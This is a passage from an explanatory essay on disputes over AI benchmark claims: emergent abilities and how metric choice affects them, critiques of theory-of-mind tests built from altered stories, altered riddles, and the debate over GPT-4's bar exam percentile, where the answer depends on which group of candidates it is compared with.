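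To check whether exact matching had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The two clusters remained. The worst token is still a harsh standard, so their experiment with MMLU is a useful addition. MMLU, one of the exams the Chinese group had used, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Zhao and colleagues took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. Some of the retrained models scored near 0% and others 25% or more, and the split also appeared in their ordinary loss.

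Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so a lack of subject knowledge alone could not explain scores near 0%. The models with those scores had not learned to answer in the required format. The jump was real, but it had more to do with following the test's instructions than with knowledge of history or law.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) at New York University then looked inside models for the cause in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They examined models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using copies that the developers had saved during training. In one task, a model sees the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to produce the 9. The answer is a single token, so L is 1 and no errors can compound. Even so, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny for much of the training and then rose sharply between one saved copy and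 the next. The timing varied randomly between training runs, but the rise usually came earlier in larger models.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. The relevant heads had spread their attention across the whole sequence, but after the jump they concentrated on the few positions that mattered, such as the previous number and its earlier appearance. When the researchers inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy after the jump into the copy before it, the earlier copy recovered most of the missing performance.

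Inserting the patterns is stronger evidence than another graph because it identifies a specific change inside the model that produces the ability. The group also built artificial tasks for which they knew the ideal attention pattern. Training stalled for long periods and then advanced suddenly. The stalls vanished when the researchers steered attention towards the right positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model learns many small skills abruptly but at different times, so the overall loss falls smoothly even though particular abilities appear suddenly.

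They tested only elementary tasks and models under a billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger models and harder skills may behave differently. The jump they observed most directly happened during the training of one model, whereas the 2022 claim was about models of different sizes. But they found some changes that no choice of metric could have created.

### Smooth scores can still be hard to predict

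A change can be sharp without being unpredictable, and vice versa, though both sides often treated the two as if they went together. For example, water boils suddenly but at a known temperature, while a share price usually moves in small steps but few people can predict where it will be next year.

If the Stanford explanation were complete, predicting a larger model's score should be fairly easy. A researcher could measure p in small models, extend the curve to the larger one, and calculate p^L. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it allowed this, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that it did. Schaeffer and colleagues had not supplied any in 2023. They had predicted how existing models' answers would score under different metrics, which is much easier than predicting the score of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

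Schaeffer took up this problem with a larger group, including Schoelkopf, in 2024. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* follows multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation, using five families of models and 12 benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write. The tester then considers only the listed options and works out the correct answer's share of their total probability. The model's choice is the option with the largest share.

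The second step is the main reason the score is hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives a probability of 2% to the correct answer and 1% to each of three wrong ones. The correct answer has the largest share of the total, 40%, so the model is marked right. A larger model gives 4% to the correct answer, 6% to one of the wrong answers and 1% to each of the other two. The correct answer's probability has doubled, but its share has dropped to 33%, and the model is marked wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change.

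On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, the group calculated how closely models' results on each question tracked the computing used to train them. When the result was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the group compared the correct answer's probability with those of the wrong options, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

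The Brier score did not make performance easier to forecast, because it also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. The same metric had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, and Schaeffer's critics could fairly say that a smoother curve had not improved forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, but they think forecasts might become possible if researchers can also find scaling laws for wrong answers.

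The Harvard results also complicate forecasting. If models of the same size can succeed or fail depending on the random seed, the best available forecast may be a probability of success. One model's failure is also poor evidence that others of its size would fail. Among the models trained to add, some succeeded at much smaller sizes than the size at which success became typical.

### When only the exact answer counts

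Wei's other main argument was that exact matching often measures what users want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but neither is any use, and he thought any scheme of partial credit would be arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, scores 98 above 41 because 98 has only one wrong digit, even though it is out by 60 and 41 is out by only 3.

This is a good reason to report exact-match scores, but it does not answer the Stanford argument, which was about why the scores jumped. A metric can be the right one for users and still give a misleading picture of how a model learns. Employers care whether a job applicant has passed the driving test, but an instructor who recorded only passes and fails could not tell from those records which pupils were nearly ready.

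People who assess model safety need both kinds of information. Partial-credit scores can show that a model is getting closer to a dangerous ability while its success rate is still near zero, and a test with thousands of questions can detect successes that a shorter one would miss. This makes the Stanford paper useful to anyone who shares the worry that Ganguli and colleagues raised.

Changing the metric doesn't remove the worry. In the table above, a gradual improvement in per-token accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90 raises the share of fully correct answers from 17% to 59%. If a harmful task only works when every part is right, the risk grows at the faster rate. Calling the jump an artefact of the metric would then be little comfort, because the metric would be measuring what the system can accomplish. Partial-credit scores also exist only for tasks that somebody has thought to test.

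### What the paper claimed and what Stanford announced

Schaeffer and colleagues were fairly careful about the scope of their conclusion. They wrote that earlier claims of emergence "might likely be a mirage", but said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They could rerun only the GPT-3 family, since outsiders had no access to most of the other models. In one passage they went further and called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities.

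Stanford's publicity for the paper left out most of its caution. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes the subheading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The article mentions an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments, partly because of unpredictable "emergent capabilities", and suggests that readers can perhaps set that concern aside. Schaeffer himself told HAI that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

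The paper's evidence does not support this. The researchers rescored answers from existing models on tasks with known solutions, and forecast nothing about a future model. AGI also has no agreed test, let alone one with a stored answer of L tokens, so there is no obvious curve to extend. The group's later work found that even ordinary multiple-choice scores are hard to predict.

The correction was sound for arithmetic. The jumps in the published scores were real, but Wei and colleagues had too little evidence to infer a sudden change in GPT-3's arithmetic ability. Others, and at times the researchers who made the correction, went too far by extending it to emergent abilities in general. The thresholds that the Chinese group found and the attention experiments at New York University are good evidence that some changes are abrupt under any reasonable metric.

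This research provides little evidence about the frontier models of 2026. The original dispute was about models from 2022 or earlier, and the most recent experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times to see how often it succeeds. To show that new abilities are foreseeable, a developer would have to publish forecasts of a large model's performance on many different tasks before training it, then report how many were right.

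## Changing the test items: theory of mind

Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore models' existing answers, but a critic who suspects that a model has memorised its answers needs new questions. Psychologists wrote many such questions during a dispute about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe.

Psychologists often test theory of mind in children with a false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. A child who says "the box" has confused what Sally believes with what is true. In another version, the child sees a misleading container, such as a crayon box full of sweets, and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

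### A claim of spontaneous emergence

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that OpenAI's models had begun to pass such tasks. Kosinski, a Stanford researcher, posted the first version in February 2023. He used newly written stories because the models had probably read the classic ones. GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the tasks, which he compared to the level of a nine-year-old. A later version lowered this to 90%, the level of a seven-year-old, and added GPT-4 at 95%.

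Nobody had designed the models to do this. Kosinski suggested that they might have acquired the ability as a by-product of learning language. Human writing is full of characters who believe different things, so a system that predicts it would do better if it kept track of who believes what. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) disputes his conclusion but calls the idea "not an unreasonable claim", because language and theory of mind are closely linked in child development. Kosinski's title included "may have", but Discover Magazine's headline, *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind*, did not.

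He argued that either the models have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it and psychologists need to re-examine ones they have used on children for decades.

### The transparent bag

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, challenged the premise that models pass the tests. Ullman took two of Kosinski's stories, including one about a character called Sam and a mislabelled bag, and changed details in ways that should change the answer.

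| | Kosinski's story | Ullman's altered story |
|---|---|---|
| The bag | It holds popcorn, but the label says "chocolate" | The same, but the bag is made of transparent plastic |
| What Sam does | She finds the bag, can't see inside, and reads the label | She finds the bag and reads the label |
| What Sam should believe is in it | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| GPT-3.5's answer | Chocolate (99% probability) | Chocolate (95% probability) |

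GPT-3.5 also answered "chocolate" when the story stated that Sam could not read, when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would expect to find the cat in the basket. But when Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, the model again answered "the basket", with 99% probability, although Mark had moved it himself.

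Perturbed items like these are useful because they can detect a model that has learned only that characters in such stories look in the wrong place. Such a model would pass every standard false-belief task, even with new names and objects, but would fail when the character had a way of knowing the truth.

Ullman's results were also fragile. When he asked what Sam loves eating instead of what she believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn in the transparent version, by 58% to 36%. He had first reported a failure on this question too, but later traced it to an accidental double space in his prompt. The correction supports his view that the model was unreliable, because an extra space should not affect what Sam believes. But it also means one answer to one prompt is poor evidence of success or failure.

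### Counting the failures

Ullman described eight alterations of two stories and said he had not listed every case he tried, so readers could not tell how often GPT-3.5 still answered correctly after a change. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) measured this. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner.

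The group applied Ullman's alterations to as many of Kosinski's 40 stories as they could, and added stories in which the label was correct. On stories about moved objects, GPT-4 got 97.5% of the original false-belief questions right. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move and 68.8% when the question was about the other person. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent or when the object was on top of them instead of inside.

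Each type had only about 15 examples, so the percentages are uncertain. But a score of zero on a whole category is much stronger evidence than one odd answer, and the group got similar results when they repeated the test. An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with objects on top. Shapira and colleagues suggest that developers trained newer models to be cooperative, which may lead the models to treat every detail in a story as important, including a label that the character has no reason to believe.

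The group also tested 15 models on a wider range of social-reasoning tasks, and none did well on all of them. They concluded that models had some theory-of-mind abilities but not robust ones. They also proposed that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general.

They mostly asked for answers without any written reasoning, because the claims they were checking were based on answers obtained the same way. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on one set of questions from 70% to 73% but lowered it on another from 79% to 72%. They did not report this comparison for the transparent containers.

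### Kosinski's rebuilt test

Kosinski revised his test in response to criticism. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2024, contains the final version, which has 40 tasks of eight short stories each. One is a false-belief story and three are true-belief controls, in which a small change means the character should know the truth. In the popcorn task, for example, Sam opens the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is inside. The other four stories swap the objects, so that chocolate is in the bag and the label says "popcorn".

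After each story, the model completes one sentence about what is really there and another about what the character believes. Each task has 16 of these prompts, for 640 in all, and a model solves a task only if it gets all 16 right. Guessing between the two objects would solve a task with a probability of 1 in 65,536, and a model that always answered as if the character were wrong would fail the controls.

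Scores fell substantially. The table includes results from an intermediate revision, as reported in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*.

| Model | Early 2023 version with GPT-4 | Intermediate revision | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 davinci-003 (November 2022) | 90% | 35% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | – | 35% | 20% |
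| GPT-4 | 95% | 90% | 75% |

The November 2022 model's estimated level had dropped from that of a nine-year-old to below that of an average three-year-old, although the model had not changed. The critics were right that the original evidence was too weak to support the claim about GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did much better, and Kosinski rated it level with six-year-olds. He noted that his scoring was stricter than is usual in studies of people, so these ages should not be taken too literally.

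The 16-prompt rule has the same effect as exact-match scoring in the emergence debate. If errors are independent, a score of 20% corresponds to getting about 90% of individual prompts right, and GPT-4's 75% to about 98%. The rule also makes it harder to interpret the effect of the controls. Davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected flaws in the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. The second drop could mean that the model had been relying on a shortcut. But if the 60% was based on four prompts per task, requiring 16 correct answers would have reduced it to about 13% even if the new stories were no harder. Separate scores for the true-belief stories would be more informative.

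None of Kosinski's controls used a transparent container or put the object on top of the container, the two changes on which GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-4's high score on his test is therefore compatible with the failures Shapira and colleagues found. The score is good evidence that GPT-4 did more than assume everyone was mistaken, but not that it could handle every ordinary way a person might learn the truth.

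Kosinski argued that Ullman's few examples could not show how often models fail, and that a failure might have nothing to do with theory of mind. Perhaps GPT-3.5 failed because it didn't understand transparency, just as disadvantaged children once failed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was.

### Why the models fail

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues tested that suggestion in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025). They took 14 transparent-container stories from Shapira and colleagues' dataset and added one missing step of reasoning at a time. If spelling out a step improved the score, the model had probably been failing to make that step by itself. They gave each story to each model 20 times. Guessing between the two foods would score 50%.

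| Change to the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
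| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | – | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

These results give little support to Kosinski's explanation. Telling the models that anyone could see inside made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container helped somewhat, but only adding that she recognised the contents led to a large improvement. GPT-4 apparently failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container of ice cream will know what is in it.

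The last two rows are checks on that interpretation. A sentence of the same length about recognising the label raised GPT-4's score to only 27%, which suggests that the extra sentence didn't help just by putting more words between the label and the question. Using "visualises" raised the score to 56%, still far below 90%, so mentioning any mental act may explain some of the improvement but not all of it.

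Pi and colleagues conclude that the models were doing more than matching stories to familiar ones, because the repaired stories were no closer to the standard task than the ones the models had failed. This is a fair reply to the strongest reading of Ullman's results, but it does not show that GPT-4 had a robust theory of mind, as the group acknowledges. Understanding that seeing leads to knowing is arguably part of theory of mind. The successful sentence also nearly gives away the answer, since telling a reader that Anna recognises the ice cream more or less tells them what she believes.

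### Would people pass?

Ullman assumed that his alterations would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind, but he did not test them on people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested people on them in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, after a reviewer asked them to test the models on altered stories. The GPT models performed poorly, as in earlier studies, but the 757 human participants also failed on half of the altered items.

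According to the *Peer Review Information* published by Nature Human Behaviour, people did badly when the character could learn the truth only after returning to the room, and better when the character had already learned it, for instance from a phone call. The difficult kind would include stories with a transparent box or with a cat sitting on top of a box. A reader asked where John will look may be thinking of the moment he opens the door, before he has seen anything. People may have misread the difficult stories or understood them differently from Ullman, but it would be absurd to conclude that they lacked theory of mind.

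In another of the reviewer's trick stories, Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves it with Beth. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out, but moves them to the front pocket only after Anna has returned. GPT-4 wrongly said that Anna would look in the side pocket. The reviewer guessed that child psychologists who had read too many of these stories would make the same mistake if they skimmed.

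This matters for Ullman's more general principle that outlying failures should outweigh average success. He imagines a machine that correctly answers 100 easy multiplication questions such as 5 × 5, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but it has probably memorised the easy answers instead of learning to multiply.

The principle protects against a test full of questions that a system can answer without the ability. Suppose a model that tracks beliefs would fail an altered story 5% of the time, and a model that only follows the familiar plot would fail it 90% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds of plot-following over belief-tracking by 18. Successes on standard stories do not offset this, because both kinds of model would pass them.

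But the calculation depends on how often someone with the ability would fail. If that figure is 50% instead of 5%, the same failure multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Most people who know how to multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. A critic who tries enough alterations will eventually make any system or person fail. Failures deserve extra weight when they recur across many similar items and when people given the same wording succeed. Shapira and colleagues proposed that one failed task rules out theory of mind in general. That rule is too strict, because many people would not meet it either.

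Ullman did not want to publish a large set of altered stories, because developers could train models on it and the models might pass without learning anything more general. He also held that even a model that passed every variation might lack theory of mind, because people judge minds partly by the process that produces the behaviour. This position is coherent, but it means no test score could ever be strong evidence that a model has theory of mind. Other evidence would have to come from inside the model, or from experiments designed to distinguish between the possible processes. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends such experiments, which researchers already use with animals, and suggests testing whether simple learned associations could explain Kosinski's results.

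### When new items rescue a failure

Strachan and colleagues also showed that changing the questions can reveal an ability that the original test missed. In one story from their faux pas test, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not make this clear, which the official scoring counted as wrong. When they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 gave the right answer every time, so it could make the inference but had avoided stating it as certain.

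Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had beaten people on the original version, where the correct answer was always that the speaker did not know. The researchers wrote new versions in which the speaker probably did know, or in which there was no evidence either way. People and the GPT models adjusted their answers, but Llama 2 did not, which showed that its high score had come from a tendency to assume the speaker did not know.

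### The same argument about letter strings

The dispute over letter-string analogies followed a similar course. Webb and colleagues reported success, Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and Webb's group replied that the new puzzles also tested counting. For example, suppose the alphabet begins q, d, m, a, z, k. If "q d m a" becomes "q d m z", then "d m a z" becomes "d m a k", because the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one. Someone who understands the rule must still find z in an unfamiliar list and move one place along, and some puzzles require more than one step.

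Webb's reply is stronger than the defence of GPT-4 on transparent containers. A person can understand an analogy and still lose count, so it is reasonable to give a model a counting program and see whether it finds the rule. Theory of mind is much harder to separate from the knowledge that people recognise what they see.

### Altered riddles in 2026

All the theory-of-mind scores above, including those in the 2025 SCALPEL paper, come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current systems. A study of riddles used the same method on much newer models.

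*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 riddles and made a version of each without the trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday and leaves three days later, also on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the horse's name is no longer needed to explain the timing. The original and altered versions were about the same length, whereas some other critics make puzzles harder by making them longer.

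The group tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times on each item. They also gave 100 people six items each. On average, the models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models gave an answer based on a trick that was not there.

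The human participants saw the same wording as the models and usually took it literally, even though a question that ends "How is that possible?" invites the reader to look for a trick. The researchers accept that looking for one might be a rational response to experience. The result is still more convincing than Ullman's, because most of the models lacked an ability that people demonstrably have.

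The researchers also tested for memorisation by showing each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This pattern is better evidence that models were wrongly recalling the original riddles than the difference in average scores, which could also arise if the altered questions were confusing in some other way.

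However, the paper's conclusion that "current LLMs" lack this flexibility is too broad. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% across both kinds of riddle, so even if it solved every genuine one, it must have solved at least about 82% of the altered ones, roughly the same as the human participants. Fascendini and colleagues also ran all nine models without their extended reasoning modes, so the results describe how these models answer immediately. A model that first reasoned through the cowboy riddle might notice that three days after Friday is Monday.

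## Changing the comparison group: GPT-4 and the bar exam

A critic can also accept a model's answers and score but dispute only the group of people it is ranked against. That happened to OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 outscored about 90% of US bar exam takers.

### The exam and the claim

Each state licenses its own lawyers, but most states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. The exam takes 12 hours over two days and has a maximum score of 400. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions for up to 200 points and write six essays for up to 120. They can earn another 80 points on two practical tasks, in which they receive a file of facts and legal sources and draft a document such as a memo. A strong result on one part can make up for a weak one on another. When GPT-4 took the exam, states set their pass marks between 260 and 273.

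Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, scored GPT-4 at 297, with 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks. They had posted a draft in March 2023, when OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 and places it "around the top 10% of test takers". The older GPT-3.5 scored 213, which OpenAI placed in the bottom 10%.

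A score of 297 passes in every state that uses the exam. The 90th-percentile ranking had much weaker support, because the NCBE does not publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, checked the sources OpenAI cited for its exam percentiles and found that none covered the bar exam. The draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote, citing a chart "from a recent exam administration". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the benchmark was the Illinois exam of February 2019.

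### How one score can have two ranks

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it depends on the group as well as the score. In an invented example, one group's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 265 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 25. A score of 297 is 32 points, or 1.28 standard deviations, above the mean and higher than about 90% of the group's scores. In a second group with the same spread but a mean of 285, a score of 297 is only 0.48 standard deviations above the mean and higher than about 68% of scores.

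The real groups were similar to the invented ones. In the Illinois charts that Martínez used, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

### Four comparison groups

Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that GPT-4 came close to the 90th percentile among February candidates in Illinois. But most February candidates have already failed the exam. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeaters. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) shows that pass rates still differ between sittings, with 41% of Illinois candidates passing in February 2026 and 71% in July.

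GPT-4 fell to the 68th percentile when compared with July candidates in Illinois. The July group still includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of candidates nationally and score about 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice part.

Nobody publishes a distribution of scores for first-time candidates alone, so Martínez had to estimate one. Their mean on the multiple-choice part was 143.8. Examiners scale the written part to match, so he doubled this to get an overall mean of 287.6. He then worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate, using the formula

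σ = (x − μ) / z

where σ is the standard deviation, x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the pass mark. The pass rate determines z if scores follow a bell curve. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, which puts 298 at the 62nd percentile.

Finally, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. By his figures, about 31 of every 100 first-time candidates fail, 31 pass with a lower score than GPT-4, and 38 score higher. GPT-4 therefore outscores 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%.

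| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

These figures come from the published paper's results section. In the preprint, Martínez (2023) put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed. He later changed how he estimated the spread. The published abstract still gives the 48th percentile, but the results section and the arithmetic above both support the 45th.

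The 15th percentile for written work is the least reliable number in the table. To get it, Martínez assumed that everyone who scored below 135 on the written part failed the whole exam. He admits this is implausible, since good multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. Some people with written scores below 135 must have passed, so GPT-4's true rank among those who passed was probably a little higher.

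### Which group is the right one?

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile estimate and considered it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither point explains why February candidates are the right comparison. The July chart Martínez used was from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic.

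OpenAI wrote "test takers" without mentioning February, which taken literally includes everyone who sits the exam in a year. Illinois had 718 candidates in February 2026 and 2,259 in July. Weighting the two older charts by those numbers would put GPT-4 at roughly the 73rd percentile. The correction was therefore sound, because OpenAI presented a 90th-percentile rank within an unusually weak group as a rank among candidates in general.

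The lowest percentile is not necessarily the most accurate. First-time candidates are a sensible group for comparing GPT-4 with law graduates, while those who passed are closer to practising lawyers. But being at the 45th percentile of those who passed does not make GPT-4 a nearly average lawyer. A new lawyer who scored exactly 270 ranks at the bottom of this group despite being fully qualified. Martínez also points out that candidates have little reason to aim higher than a pass, so their scores may not show the best they could do.

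Most of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 also remained after the correction. Martínez put GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates, 60 percentile points below GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was also at about the 2nd percentile among February candidates, so OpenAI's figure of 10th was too high even in the comparison that favoured GPT-4.

### The score itself

Some accounts misstated GPT-4's bar exam score. Illinois Tech's press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reported that GPT-4 "scored a 75 percent on the bar exam", but that was its accuracy on only the multiple-choice part. LLM Stats' model-ranking page *Uniform Bar Exam* lists GPT-4's score as 0.900, which is apparently its percentile rank. Its score of 298 out of 400 would be 0.745.

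Martínez calculated the percentiles from the reported score, then checked the score separately. He gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions 50 times, with different prompts and randomness settings. It averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.7% Katz and colleagues reported.

Larger changes to the prompt did affect the result. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when Martínez just asked it to answer each question, and 79.5% when he used the best earlier settings and added worked examples. Among people who passed, this moved its multiple-choice rank from the 48th percentile to the 82nd. That 34-point difference is larger than the 26-point range in the table's multiple-choice column. Anyone reporting a model's percentile therefore needs to describe the prompt as well as the comparison group.

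He had more serious doubts about the written part. Official graders train for the work, follow a detailed marking guide, and first mark 30 practice essays to make sure they agree. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from real candidates in Maryland, without knowing what marks those answers received. At first the graders also knew which answers came from the model. Good marks for legal essays were somewhat surprising because GPT-4 had done badly on other writing exams. On a school-level English literature exam, for example, OpenAI put it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

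GPT-4 also took the exam under different conditions from human candidates. Katz and colleagues gave it one part of each essay question at a time because this produced more detailed answers, while human candidates have to divide up the questions themselves.

In their published paper, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading. Two of them, a law professor and a licensed attorney, agreed on each essay mark and tried to err on the strict side. Colleagues who saw a selection of the answers gave them the same or higher marks. The team also published all the answers and invited readers to judge for themselves.

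This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4 passed. With 157 points from multiple choice, it needed only 113 from the written part to reach 270, and the team gave it 140. The defence is less convincing for GPT-4's percentile, because many candidates have similar scores. Martínez calculated that a written score only nine points lower would move GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates on that part. Using another model to mark the essays would not be reliable either. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study based on a Polish legal exam, concludes that human examiners are still indispensable when marks depend on the quality of legal argument.

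### From exam marks to legal work

Even if GPT-4 had outscored 90% of first-time candidates, this would be weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's job. The Uniform Bar Exam tests general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions don't resemble the work lawyers do for clients. People also take the exam without books, while GPT-4 was trained on so much text that Martínez compares its position to taking the exam "open-book".

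Bubeck's warning about GPT-4's mock job interviews also applies to the bar exam, whose designers could take other human abilities for granted. A person who passes can probably also interview a client or notice that a document is missing, but a language model with the same score may be unable to do either.

GPT-4's results on a narrower legal task illustrate the problem. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training for language models, describes a test in which a model decides whether one passage directly supports, indirectly supports or contradicts another. Lawyers make this judgement whenever they cite a case. GPT-4 scored 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would get about 0.3. This was the research team's own test, and a human score would help to show how hard it is, but few people would expect such a result from someone who scored in the top 10% on the bar exam.

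Katz and colleagues warned that GPT-4 might invent sources or misread facts, and recommended that people check its work. They did not claim that it could replace lawyers.

### Newer models

LLM Stats lists only GPT-4 for the complete bar exam, so the best evidence about newer systems comes from other legal exams. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at about the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that a language model has since answered every question on an official test correctly.

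Law professors at the University of Maryland have also graded models on the same curve as their own students, so the comparison group is clear. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo's answers earned grades from B+ down to D, while those of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 earned between A+ and B three semesters later. When the professors tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, its grades ranged from A+ to B+. According to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), they saw no noticeable improvement over o3, but cautioned that their sample was small. Both o3 and GPT-5.5 still did far better than GPT-4-turbo.

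Models that match or beat people on multiple-choice questions can still do worse on written answers. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the top scorers on four Indian law exams, a much more demanding comparison than with all candidates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top scorers on every exam with fixed answers. However, on written papers from the exam for advocates at India's Supreme Court, all five graders gave Gemini a lower total than the human answers. The gap ranged from 9 to 50 points depending on the grader, so the size of the human advantage is very uncertain.

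Anyone who wants to rank a current model against bar candidates will also need new data. In July 2026, ten jurisdictions were due to switch to a new version of the exam, which ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026) describes as more focused on lawyering skills than on memorisation. Its scores run from 500 to 750, and the NCBE warns against comparing them with scores from the older exam.

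Tests of legal tasks avoid some of these problems by judging the work directly. The legal AI company Harvey reported that GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% on Harvey's own benchmark, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026). The model got a perfect score on 43% of the tasks, so a lawyer who relied on it would have to check every answer to find what it missed on the rest.

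## Checking the questions: leaked answers and wrong answer keys

A percentile is only as reliable as the score it is based on, which depends on the test's questions and answer key. Contamination raises scores. Errors in the answer key can raise or lower them, but most known errors mark correct answers wrong, which lowers scores.

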